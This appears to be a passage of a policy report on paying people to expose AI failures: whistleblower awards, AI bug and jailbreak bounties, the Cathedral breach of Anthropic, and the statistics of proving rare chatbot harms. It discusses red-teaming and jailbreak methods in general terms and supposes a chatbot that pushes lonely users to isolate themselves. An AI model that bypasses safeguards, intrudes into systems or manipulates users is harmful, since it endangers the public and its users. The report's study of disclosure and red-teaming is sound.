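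Companies objected from the start that rewards would tempt employees to bypass internal hotlines and report straight to the government. Vishal Baloria, Carol Marquardt and Christine Wiedman found that the share prices of companies that had lobbied against the programme did better than those of similar companies on days when the rules became more likely to take effect. Investors apparently expected the threat of whistleblowers to do those companies more good than harm. The SEC has also tried to address the objection by allowing a larger percentage to people who report internally first.

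### The Justice Department's smaller, faster payments

On 20 October 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, which pays $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges. Tipsters do not have to wait for a conviction or for the government to collect any money. The department argues that people will report sooner if they know roughly how much they will get and when. Tipsters can still qualify for larger awards elsewhere if the case ends in a big fine.

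The information must be original and concern federal health care crimes or fraud on government programmes such as food assistance, student aid and small-business loans. The person providing it must not have taken an active part in the fraud. The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) particularly emphasizes hospices, home health care, day care and special services, and does not list AI. A tip about a clinic whose managers knowingly let software invent diagnoses could qualify, but one about a start-up that lied to investors about its AI would not.

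The awards are too small for most employees who would be risking their careers. The engineer in the first section expected to spend $30,000 on a claim and lose $150,000 in earnings. Even if charges were certain, the maximum award would cover only the cost of the claim. The programme makes more sense for a patient's relative who notices that a hospice has billed for visits that never took place. The programme will run for three years at first, and the Treasury has committed $25 million, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Describes Uncapped 1% Fraud Reward as DOJ Sets $30,000 Early-Award Limit* (2026). That would pay for about 830 maximum awards.

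President Donald Trump said that whistleblowers would receive 1% of the fraud they reported, with no limit, and that he would personally decide who deserved it, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will compensate fraud whistleblowers* (2026). But the official website caps the payment at $30,000, and the department's terms give it sole discretion over awards. A tipster would therefore have little recourse if the department paid nothing.

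In *The Joker's Wild*, Edward Baker (2026) doubts that the programme adds much. Baker points out that the Justice Department has had another award programme since August 2024, which also covers health care fraud but pays only after a company forfeits more than $1 million. Whistleblowers can already sue on the government's behalf over much of the rest. Baker concedes that the long wait under other programmes is a legitimate concern for people who have risked their reputations.

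Paying when charges are filed also means paying before a court has tested the evidence. Prosecutors must believe they have a case, which filters out the worst tips, but some of the people they charge will be innocent. The defence can also tell a jury that the main witness has already collected a reward.

The new payments could also push companies to hurry their internal investigations, which could backfire, according to experts in Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies*. A company that promptly reports its own misconduct can often expect gentler treatment from prosecutors, but it may lose that advantage if an employee reports it first. A hospital that suspects its billing software is making errors might need months to find out whether they were innocent. If it reports after two weeks, it may accuse the wrong people or miss half of the problem. But the overbilling would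 continue during a slower investigation, so some haste may be worthwhile.

### When lying about AI leads to an award

The SEC programme covers AI washing aimed at investors, but the first cases were too small to qualify for an award. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had claimed that its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments, which the SEC said it could not do. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Delphia's penalty was $225,000 and Global Predictions' was $175,000, both far below the $1 million in sanctions required for an award.

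In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the vast majority of orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's poor financial condition. A tip about the claim would therefore have earned no award under the programme, even though investors had heard the claim and the SEC had established that it was false.

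The threshold limits the time SEC lawyers spend processing claims. It also makes the award depend on the wrongdoer's size and solvency as well as on the quality of the evidence. The larger AI cases have involved start-ups that raised tens of millions of dollars. In June 2024, for example, the SEC accused Ilit Raz, founder of the recruitment company Joonko, of raising at least $21 million by lying about the customers and revenue of its AI-based service.

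An insider's award for reporting Nate, the shopping app from the first section, would depend on how much the SEC collected. If the SEC won an order for the $40 million that Nate's founder raised, the case would easily pass the threshold. But Nate had run out of money before the charges, and the founder may have little left. If the SEC collected $2 million, the award would be between $200,000 and $600,000, probably near the top of that range. An employee who reported the same lie at a profitable company that could pay the full $40 million might earn $4 million to $12 million.

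Once the SEC's own case qualifies, the whistleblower can also claim a share of what the Justice Department collects in a related criminal case. Seven people received such awards in fiscal 2024.

Outsiders can earn awards too, and they made up about 38% of recipients that year. But the SEC made only four awards for independent analysis alone and six for a mix of analysis and first-hand knowledge, compared with 37 for first-hand knowledge alone. Those numbers are not encouraging for a researcher who works from published papers and company filings. Someone who tests a product and records how it behaves is arguably in a better position, because the results are facts that nobody else has. For the SEC to charge the company with deliberate fraud, the tester would still need evidence that it knew its claims were false or was reckless about them.

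The SEC has given these cases more attention since February 2025, when it set up a unit of about 30 specialists whose priorities include fraud involving AI. The Federal Trade Commission pursues companies that exaggerate to consumers what their AI can do, but Congress has given it no comparable programme for paying tipsters.

### The complaint about OpenAI's employee agreements

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the agreements OpenAI made its employees sign. According to their letter, the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it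 had already removed terms forbidding former staff to criticise the company.

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. The rule also applies to companies that are not listed. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing employees waive whistleblower awards.

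The SEC brought 11 cases for impeding whistleblowers in fiscal 2024, more than in any earlier year. In the largest, the brokerage J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million for asking hundreds of clients to sign settlements that impeded them from reporting possible violations to the SEC. A whistleblower whose tip led to a fine that large could receive $1.8 million to $5.4 million, but would receive nothing for a tip that led to a fine like Monolith's.

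The SEC announced no charges against OpenAI in the year after the complaint became public. If it had imposed a large fine, the programme could have paid the whistleblowers for exposing an agreement that kept employees quiet about dangers. But it might pay nothing to an employee who exposed one of those dangers.

### A dangerous model without a lie

Suppose a safety tester at a publicly traded AI developer finds that a new model gives a beginner usable instructions for making a biological weapon. The tester warns the managers, who release the model anyway. The company has told investors only that its models could be misused in ways that cause serious harm. If the tester sends the results to the SEC, the agency may have nothing to charge, because securities law does not make it illegal to sell a dangerous product. Without a sanction, the SEC cannot pay the tester an award, however many people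 the model puts at risk.

The result changes, even though the model is equally dangerous, if the company's annual report says that independent experts approved every model before release and no expert saw this one. The SEC could then charge the company with misleading investors. If the SEC collected $50 million, a whistleblower awarded 20% would receive $10 million.

Even a false statement about safety has to be material to investors, an obstacle much like the one short sellers face. A lie that conceals $50 million of likely costs may be immaterial at a company worth $2 trillion. The SEC would have a better case against a developer that attracts customers and investors by falsely promising to be careful, because the promise concerns what it is selling. Securities fraud law also covers what private developers tell their investors.

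In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, where a company says nothing about a subject. They can sue over a half-truth, such as describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. The SEC can still charge a listed company that leaves out information its filings must contain, so the tester might have a claim if the danger threatened the company's business and the filings should have mentioned it. But the case would concern what investors needed to know, and the public's safety would matter only through its effect on the company's finances.

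American law pays for evidence of physical danger in one industry. Since 2015 a vehicle safety programme has offered 10% to 30% of sanctions above $1 million to insiders who reveal serious defects or failures to report them. In 2021 it made its first award, of more than $24 million, to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer who had reported engine defects at Hyundai and Kia. The award did not require proof that the companies had deceived their shareholders.

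That programme could cover the AI in a self-driving car. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for omitting from its crash reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. An eligible insider whose tip led to a penalty of that size could receive $150,000 to $450,000. But only employees and contractors of vehicle makers, parts suppliers and dealerships can claim, so the tester with the dangerous model would not qualify.

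## What AI companies pay for reports of flaws

AI companies pay for reports of flaws through bug bounties. An outsider who finds a way to get instructions for a biological weapon out of an OpenAI model can earn up to $50,000 without showing that the company broke a rule or lied to anyone, whereas an employee who reports a dangerous model to the SEC earns nothing unless someone broke securities law. Bounties also avoid the years of waiting that come with a lawsuit or an agency award, but most are small and cover only a short list of flaws.

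### From report to payment

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt injection attack, like the one in the first section, that works on OpenAI's browsing agent. They check that it is within scope, then send a report through Bugcrowd, a firm that runs bounties for other companies. In the report, they explain how to reproduce the problem and how OpenAI might fix it.

OpenAI's staff then triage the report, checking that the flaw is real, new and within scope. Bounties normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a researcher can work for weeks and earn nothing because someone else reported it the day before. OpenAI runs a safety bounty that pays up to $7,500 and a security bounty that pays up to $100,000. Its staff may move a report from one to the other, which can greatly change what the researcher earns.

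Next, the staff rate how severe the flaw is. Bugcrowd's scale runs from P1, for critical flaws, to P5, for those that pose little or no risk and usually earn nothing. The top safety reward requires a high-severity, consistently reproducible problem and clear recommendations for dealing with it, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Even then, OpenAI decides whether to pay and how much. A researcher who disagrees can ask Bugcrowd, whose customer is OpenAI, to mediate.

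The researcher may also want to publish, but OpenAI's disclosure policy has asked finders to keep the details confidential until its security team authorises their release. The team aims to do so within 90 days. When OpenAI confirms a security flaw and assigns it a CVE number (the standard catalogue number for publicly known software flaws), it lists the flaw on a public page and credits the finder on request.

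### The main programmes compared

In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum reward for reports of security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000 (*Security on the path to AGI*). On 2 November 2026, the company said it was "more than quadrupling" its rewards for critical findings, but it did not give a new maximum. Wright's *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (2026) points out that the company may have meant the 2025 increase. If it has instead more than quadrupled the $100,000 maximum, its top reward is now over $400,000.

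OpenAI's biology bounty pays for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of dangerous questions. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 and turned the temporary contest into an ongoing private programme. It may pay smaller amounts for partial success.

Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a similar discovery, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. Microsoft runs several bounties that cover AI, and in April 2025 it offered up to $30,000 for AI flaws in its business software lines Dynamics 365 and Power Platform.

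| Programme | Maximum | What it covers | Who may take part | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty | $100,000 (March 2025; possibly higher now) | Security holes in its products and systems | Anyone | With OpenAI's permission |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | $7,500 | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of company secrets, abuse of accounts | Anyone | Same rules as the security bounty |
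| OpenAI biology bounty | $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks for dangerous biology | Accepted applicants | Restricted by a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic jailbreak bounty | $35,000 | Universal jailbreaks for dangerous biology | Accepted applicants and invited experts | Restricted by a non-disclosure agreement |
| Google AI bounty | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of users' data, theft of models | Anyone | Normally after Google has had time to fix the flaw |
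| Microsoft Dynamics 365 and Power Platform | $30,000 (April 2025) | Security flaws in AI features | Anyone | Normally after a fix |

Other developers offered less in July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven companies. Meta limited its bounties to privacy and security problems, such as ways to extract a model's training data. The institute listed no comparable programme at xAI or at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

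Anthropic's maximum reward for a universal jailbreak rose from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and is now $35,000. AI companies have strengthened their safeguards over the same period, so the increases probably reflect the growing difficulty of finding a method that works. They do not reflect the possible harm, which could run to billions of dollars if a jailbreak helped someone start an epidemic. A person who had found and reported that jailbreak first would have earned less than many engineers make in a year.

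### What finders actually earn

Most rewards are far below the maximum. According to Quinn in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, OpenAI had paid an average of $500 for two reports a few days after the Safety Bug Bounty opened in March 2026. The average payment for the security bounty over the previous three months was $590.95.

OpenAI had paid for 417 flaws through that security bounty by then. It paid for 209 in the first two years, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025), and about as many in the following year. If the recent average payout held for that whole year, all the finders together received about $123,000, slightly more than the $100,000 maximum for one critical discovery.

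According to the forum post, the safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, and the average payment over the latest three months had fallen to the $250 minimum. OpenAI had therefore probably spent no more than a few thousand dollars on a programme meant to find dangers in products that hundreds of millions of people use.

The post's author thinks the most likely reason for the low total is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Other possible reasons are that too few people knew about the bounty or that OpenAI interpreted its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders cannot tell, because the company does not publish which reports it rejected or why. The author recommends publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with reasons, so that researchers know what is worth looking for.

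Jailbreak contests pay larger prizes to fewer people. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a new set of safeguards. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic paid four of them a total of $55,000. That averages about $15 an hour, a little below California's minimum wage at the time. Many presumably took part for fun or to build a reputation, which helps explain why companies can find testers for so little money.

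Someone who needs the money would have to be more careful. Suppose a biologist would spend 100 hours on OpenAI's biology bounty and could otherwise earn $60 an hour. They would give up $6,000 in earnings, so the $50,000 prize is worth pursuing only if their chance of winning exceeds 12%. With a 5% chance, they would lose $3,500 on average. Unlike the engineer in the first section, they would not be risking a career, and they would know the result much sooner.

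The biologist would also have to be accepted into a bounty programme. OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, and both its biology bounty and Anthropic's jailbreak bounty require a non-disclosure agreement. The forum post favours lower entry requirements, or at least a clear way for people without a record in the field to qualify. In May 2025 Anthropic opened a public form for universal jailbreaks but did not promise to pay for successful ones.

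Some of this secrecy has a good reason. A company can usually close a security hole and then let the finder describe it safely. A jailbreak may have no complete fix, and the same method may work on other companies' models, so publishing it could help someone build a weapon. That risk is a good reason to withhold the method and the dangerous answers, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many reports a company received, how many it rejected and what it paid.

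### Harm that the bounties leave out

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty pays for reports in three broad areas. Two of them mainly protect OpenAI, and cover models that reveal proprietary information and ways to get around account controls, such as evading a ban. The third covers AI agents that leak private data or take other harmful actions, and benefits users more directly.

The rules also exclude problems that are easy to find or already widely known, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. This saves OpenAI from paying repeatedly for the same report. But an obvious danger can hurt more people than an obscure one, and a company can know about it for a long time without fixing it. A bounty that pays only for new flaws gives people no financial reason to document how much damage a known flaw is doing.

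A report about the chatbot used by lonely users in the first section would probably not qualify even for one of OpenAI's case-by-case rewards, because the harm builds up over weeks of conversation and the remedy might be to retrain the model. According to the forum post, the bounty's rules describe content problems as "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes".

Google gives a more practical reason for sending such complaints to the feedback button in its products. *How we're securing the AI frontier* explains that the button automatically records details engineers need to diagnose the behaviour, such as the model version and the user's context. This works well for a single bad answer but less well for a pattern, because each click reports one conversation and showing a pattern requires comparing hundreds. A researcher who collected them would not be paid for that work.

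The reward can also be too small to cover the researcher's time. At $50 an hour, 200 hours spent on those conversations would be worth $10,000. Even if OpenAI accepted the report and paid the full $7,500, the researcher would lose $2,500.

### Twitter's contest for finding bias

A company has paid for evidence of harm to ordinary users at least once. In 2020 people noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces. Twitter tested the software, found a modest bias in favour of white people and women, and largely stopped using it. In the summer of 2021 Twitter published the code and offered outsiders $7,000 in prizes for showing other ways the software was harmful.

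The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, received $3,500 for showing that the software favoured faces that were slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that it tended to crop out people with white hair and favoured Latin over Arabic script. None of these flaws was a security hole, and a flaw did not have to be illegal to win. The judges scored entries on published criteria, including the kind of harm and how many people it affected.

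Twitter did not make the contest a regular programme. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and within weeks dismissed nearly all of the team that had run the contest. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led the team, helped set up similar contests elsewhere. In early 2024 the US Defense Department offered $24,000 in prizes for finding bias in language models. These were occasional competitions with small budgets. None of the programmes in the table above pays for evidence of bias alone.

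The contest undermines the claim that such harm is too vague to reward. The judges only had to decide which entries made the best case, without knowing the exact damage. The prize money was fixed in advance, so Twitter could not save money by rejecting entries. But a contest pays only for what people find in one system during a few weeks, and models now change every few months.

### When the exposed company is the judge

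The SEC must pay an eligible whistleblower a minimum share of the sanctions collected, and a court can review a refusal. AI companies' bounty programs offer neither protection. The company with the flaw sets the reward and judges the claim, and it may also decide when, or whether, the public learns of the flaw.

Even the smallest case that qualifies for an SEC award pays at least $100,000 if the SEC collects the full sanction. That equals the published maximum of OpenAI's security bounty and is more than 13 times the maximum of its safety bounty. However, most people who apply to the SEC get nothing, and bounty hunters do not have to wait for a company to be punished.

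Companies have some reason to judge reports fairly, because researchers talk to each other, and one who feels cheated may take the next discovery elsewhere. Researchers who find security holes in ordinary software can sell them to brokers who buy for governments, sometimes for millions of dollars, which pushes prices up. There are no such buyers for evidence that a chatbot harms its users, so the developer can offer little or nothing without being outbid. A person with that evidence can still go to a journalist, unless they have signed a non-disclosure agreement.

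Companies also treat publication differently when they find the flaw themselves. Anthropic uses its models to look for holes in other organisations' software. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reports that from 2027 the company will cut its disclosure deadline for serious flaws to 30 days, because AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw. A deadline puts pressure on the other organisation to act. Outsiders who join Anthropic's jailbreak bounty sign an agreement that leaves them unable to put the same pressure on Anthropic, even though AI also makes jailbreaks easier to rediscover.

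### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026 a security start-up called Cathedral said that its AI agents, working under Anthropic's bounty programme, had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. It said they reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Four former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's short-lived cost-cutting body, had founded Cathedral earlier that year, and investors valued it at $1.4 billion (Yildirim 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers’ New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*).

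Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) or customers' conversations with Claude. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company had cut off access the same day.

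Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's cybersecurity work, said the attack took "several days". Both this and the 12-hour figure could be right, because the 12 hours may cover only the successful part. By Anthropic's account, Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software and then turned to business software that other companies had supplied.

The more important disagreement was about the rules. Graham called the approach "out of scope" because it relied on flaws in several other companies' products. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and of not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good practice in security research. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that no one had independently confirmed either account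 and that Cathedral's report was still a draft.

Anthropic has a strong argument for excluding its suppliers' software, because it cannot give anyone permission to attack another company's product that holds other customers' data. But a spy would not respect that limit, and the route the bounty excluded was the one that worked. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Washington Post's request. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the newspaper's story.

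Although Anthropic considered the report outside its rules, it closed the route and disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed it. Under most bounties, a company can act on such a report without owing the finder anything. Press accounts of the dispute do not mention a payment.

Cathedral hardly needed a bounty, because a week after the story appeared, OpenAI announced that it had hired the firm to test OpenAI's defences, and the contract is probably worth more than any bounty. An independent researcher in the same position could have ended up with no reward or contract, and possibly without the promise of protection from lawsuits that comes with the bounty.

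### The flood of AI-generated reports

AI has made it easy to find real flaws, and even easier to write a convincing report about an imaginary one. Bounties for open-source software, which anyone may use and modify and which volunteers often maintain, were the first to suffer. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data across the internet, ended their bounty because of the flood of reports. Fewer than one in twenty of those they received in 2025 were genuine.

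*AI bug bounty in 2026* cites an estimate by Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation that a maintainer takes two to eight hours to check a report. If one report in twenty is genuine, maintainers spend 40 to 160 hours checking reports for each real flaw they find. At $60 an hour, that would cost $2,400 to $9,600, several times a typical reward of $500, not counting the cost of fixing the flaw.

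Others soon followed curl:

| Programme | What changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| curl | Ended its bounty in January |
| Google's bounty for open-source software | Refused AI-generated reports from March, and has since temporarily stopped accepting reports about product flaws |
| Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws in widely used open-source software | Paused new reports by April |
| Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software | Suspended payments in April |

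Google objected that many AI-generated reports contained made-up ways to trigger a bug or described bugs that hardly mattered, and it began to demand better proof, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Nextcloud still wants reports and will work with the people who send them, but it no longer pays, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. It hopes this will deter people who send in whatever a chatbot produces, while those who care about the software continue to report flaws.

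The end of curl's bounty fits Givati's conclusion that the best reward can be zero when it would mostly attract false reports. But in Givati's model, a false report might succeed. Curl's maintainers rejected the bad reports, and the work of doing so was enough reason to end the bounty.

Better proof solves only part of the problem, because many of the new reports are correct. HackerOne, the company that runs the Internet Bug Bounty, paused it because AI was speeding up discovery and overwhelming the people who had to examine and fix the flaws, according to Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026). Bounties reward people for finding flaws but rarely pay anyone to repair them. Once AI makes flaws easy to find, a project with three volunteers may be better off spending its money on another person to help fix them.

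Companies with large budgets have changed what they pay instead. Google cut some rewards for flaws in its Chrome browser, although a complete attack on the browser can still earn $250,000. It paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026, according to SecurityWeek. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* describes Google's new preference for short reports with little beyond concrete proof that the bug exists. OpenAI also expanded its bounties during the year.

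Reports about how a chatbot behaves would be harder to sort. A computer can test a supposed attack on a browser by running it, but a claim that a chatbot manipulates lonely people would come with hundreds of pages of transcripts, which another AI could have invented in minutes. Only the company, not an outside judge, could check them against its records. The forum post suggests that companies use language models to grade reports. That would make it cheaper to accept reports from the public, but an AI company's own model would then decide which complaints about its models a person should review.

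## Proving an AI failure well enough to be paid for it

A short seller is paid when the share price falls, an SEC whistleblower when the agency collects a large sanction, and a bug bounty hunter when the company's staff can reproduce the flaw. The short seller may need the least proof, since James Chanos profited from Enron's collapse without knowing how the fraud worked.

None of these tests suits the chatbot that encourages lonely users to cut themselves off from their families. Even if its developer offered to pay for a report, staff who tried the finder's prompts a few times would probably see nothing wrong.

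### A trigger for harm that breaks no rule

A reward could be paid for showing that a model behaves differently from what its developer says about it. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that did this at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The organisers wrote deliberately unachievable claims about OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and invited people to prove them wrong. A panel considered whether each failure was important, supported by the evidence and contrary to the documentation. Participants didn't have to find a security flaw or show that anyone had been harmed. Over two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

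However, a company that expected to pay for every broken promise would promise less. A bill before Congress, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, has a definition of a flaw that would be harder to avoid. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as anything that allows the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not it has harmed anyone. But somebody would have to decide what a developer's implicit policy was. Whoever pays for reports could instead publish their own standard, for example that a chatbot may encourage isolation in no more than one in 1,000 conversations with lonely users.

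Few companies now accept anything like this. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. The policies listed harmful or insecure output as eligible 10 times and as ineligible 12 times. They listed invented facts as eligible once and as ineligible six times. Companies that refused such reports said, among other things, that the model was behaving as expected, that finders could not show real impact, or that nobody could reproduce the problem consistently. Most of the public incidents in the study concerned harmful content, while the policies concentrated on technical attacks.

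### How many trials would convince a judge?

A chatbot's behaviour is hard to reproduce because a language model usually generates its words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a harmless answer a hundred times and then a harmful one.

Suppose a finder simulates 1,000 conversations with a lonely user, and in three of them the chatbot tells the user to stop seeing their family. The observed rate is 0.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06% to 0.87%, or from about 1 in 1,600 conversations to 1 in 115. The method used to calculate this interval produces a range that includes the true rate at least 95% of the time.

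If a judge repeats the test 100 times and the true rate is 0.3%, the chance of seeing no harmful answer at all is 0.997¹⁰⁰, or 74%. A judge who rejected every report after 100 clean trials would therefore reject about three out of four true reports of this kind. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer at a true rate of p, the judge needs this many trials:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

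For a rate of 0.3%, n is about 1,000. If the true rate is at the bottom of the finder's interval, it is about 4,800. Other goals require more trials:

| What the judge wants, if the true rate is 0.3% | Trials |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once | about 1,000 |
| A 95% chance of seeing it at least three times | about 2,100 |
| A 93% chance of showing that the rate is above 0.1% | 5,000 |
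| An estimate accurate to within 0.1 percentage points | about 11,500 |

The third row applies to a standard of one in 1,000. A chatbot that only just met that standard would still produce three or more harmful answers in 1,000 conversations about 8% of the time, so the finder's result is suspicious but doesn't prove a breach. If the finder had tested the chatbot for 20 harms and it only just met the standard on each, the chance of getting at least one result this bad by luck would be 81%.

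The judge therefore needs to run new trials. They could run 5,000 and count the failure as proven if at least ten answers are harmful. A chatbot that just met the standard would fail this test only about 3% of the time, while one with a true harmful-answer rate of 0.3% would fail it 93% of the time.

OpenAI requires a reported prompt injection attack to work at least half of the time. This makes reports easy to check, because five attempts would reveal such an attack 97% of the time. The rule makes sense for an attack that a criminal wants to use on a particular victim, but it would be a poor standard for harm to ordinary users. A failure that occurs in 0.3% of conversations would produce 3,000 harmful answers a day if a million lonely users each had one conversation daily.

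These calculations assume that the simulated conversations resemble real ones. If the finder wrote scripts in which the user keeps asking for permission to leave home, 5,000 trials would precisely measure how the chatbot responds to those scripts but reveal little about how it responds to other users. The judge should therefore write some of the scripts, or draw them from real conversations with the users' consent.

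Someone also has to read the results. Reading 5,000 conversations at three minutes each would take 250 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost $12,500, which is more than OpenAI's safety bounty pays for any report. Another model could read them first, and people could then check the conversations it flagged and a sample of the rest.

The DEF CON panel had to teach participants to look for patterns. Early on, most of the reports it sent back described a single failure of a known kind. On the first day it began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for evidence of a systematic one. The $50 payments kept people interested, but they also attracted jailbreaks that participants could mass-produce, and by the evening the panel had stopped paying for those. One security engineer was frustrated by both the original standard and the change, but went on to document systematic failures and earned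 $2,350 in total.

### Changing models, missing logs and rival finders

A finder may spend weeks on a model that the developer then replaces. When OpenAI moved its biology bounty to GPT-5.6, it set a date after which only findings on that model would count. A developer could also quietly fix a flaw after receiving the report, then truthfully say that its staff cannot reproduce it. A fair judge would have to test the model as it was when the finder reported the problem, so the developer would have to keep that version available. This is easier with models like OLMo, which anyone can download and keep.

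Even the right model may behave differently outside the product. At DEF CON, a separate program called WildGuard screened requests to OLMo. While checking reports, the panel discovered that WildGuard was more permissive than expected. Instead of blocking the harmful requests it detected, it passed them back to OLMo with an instruction to refuse. Some of the failures therefore came from how the two programs were connected, and a judge who tested OLMo alone could have missed them.

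The contest's software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants could not run 1,000 trials and submit only the failures. Ordinary users can show a judge a screenshot, but screenshots are easy to fake, and only the developer has a reliable record. Someone who finds a failure could run tests through an independent service that keeps its own logs. Those logs would prove what happened in the tests, but not how often the same thing happens to real users.

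Paying only the first finder, as bounties usually do, works badly when the proof is statistical. Suppose the first finder gets 3 harmful answers in 1,000 conversations, and a second independently runs 5,000 similar conversations and gets 12. The combined result is 15 in 6,000, which narrows the confidence interval to between 0.14% and 0.41%, entirely above the standard of one in 1,000. The first finder noticed the problem, but the second supplied most of the proof. If the judge paid only the first, nobody would have a reason to run the larger test. Splitting the reward would be fairer, although the judge would have to check that the second finder had not just reworded the first report.

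Judges may also disagree about how bad a failure is. The DEF CON panel found that the harm in an answer could depend on why the user wanted it, and that some material is taboo in one culture and celebrated in another. Scale matters too, because a chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to each of them but a lot across millions. Publishing fixed rewards for different kinds of harm, as Twitter did with its scoring criteria, would settle at least some of these arguments before anyone's money depended on them.

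### Permission to run the tests

A developer may ban someone who runs thousands of trials that try to provoke harmful answers, because this looks a lot like misuse. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibited much of this research. They knew of account suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, an image generator company, repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its model copied existing works, and the artist lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions.

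Researchers could also face lawsuits under American laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copyright protection. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer seek criminal charges over good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. But companies can still sue, and testing whether a chatbot isolates lonely people may not count as security research.

The 2024 proposal has two parts. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. These usually require researchers to protect users' privacy and give the company about 90 days' notice before publishing. In a technical safe harbour, the company promises not to penalise their accounts and to restore any that it suspends by mistake. Longpre and colleagues considered it essential that the company not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith,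 a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time.

Criminals might claim to be researchers, so under the proposal people would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. Someone who used a dangerous answer to hurt people would have no protection. Checking afterwards works better for lawsuits than for account bans, since a company may need to stop a suspected attacker immediately. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, though this would favour people with the right connections.

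*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written by many of the same researchers, went further. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), it proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, legal and technical safe harbours, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports to every affected developer and track fixes.

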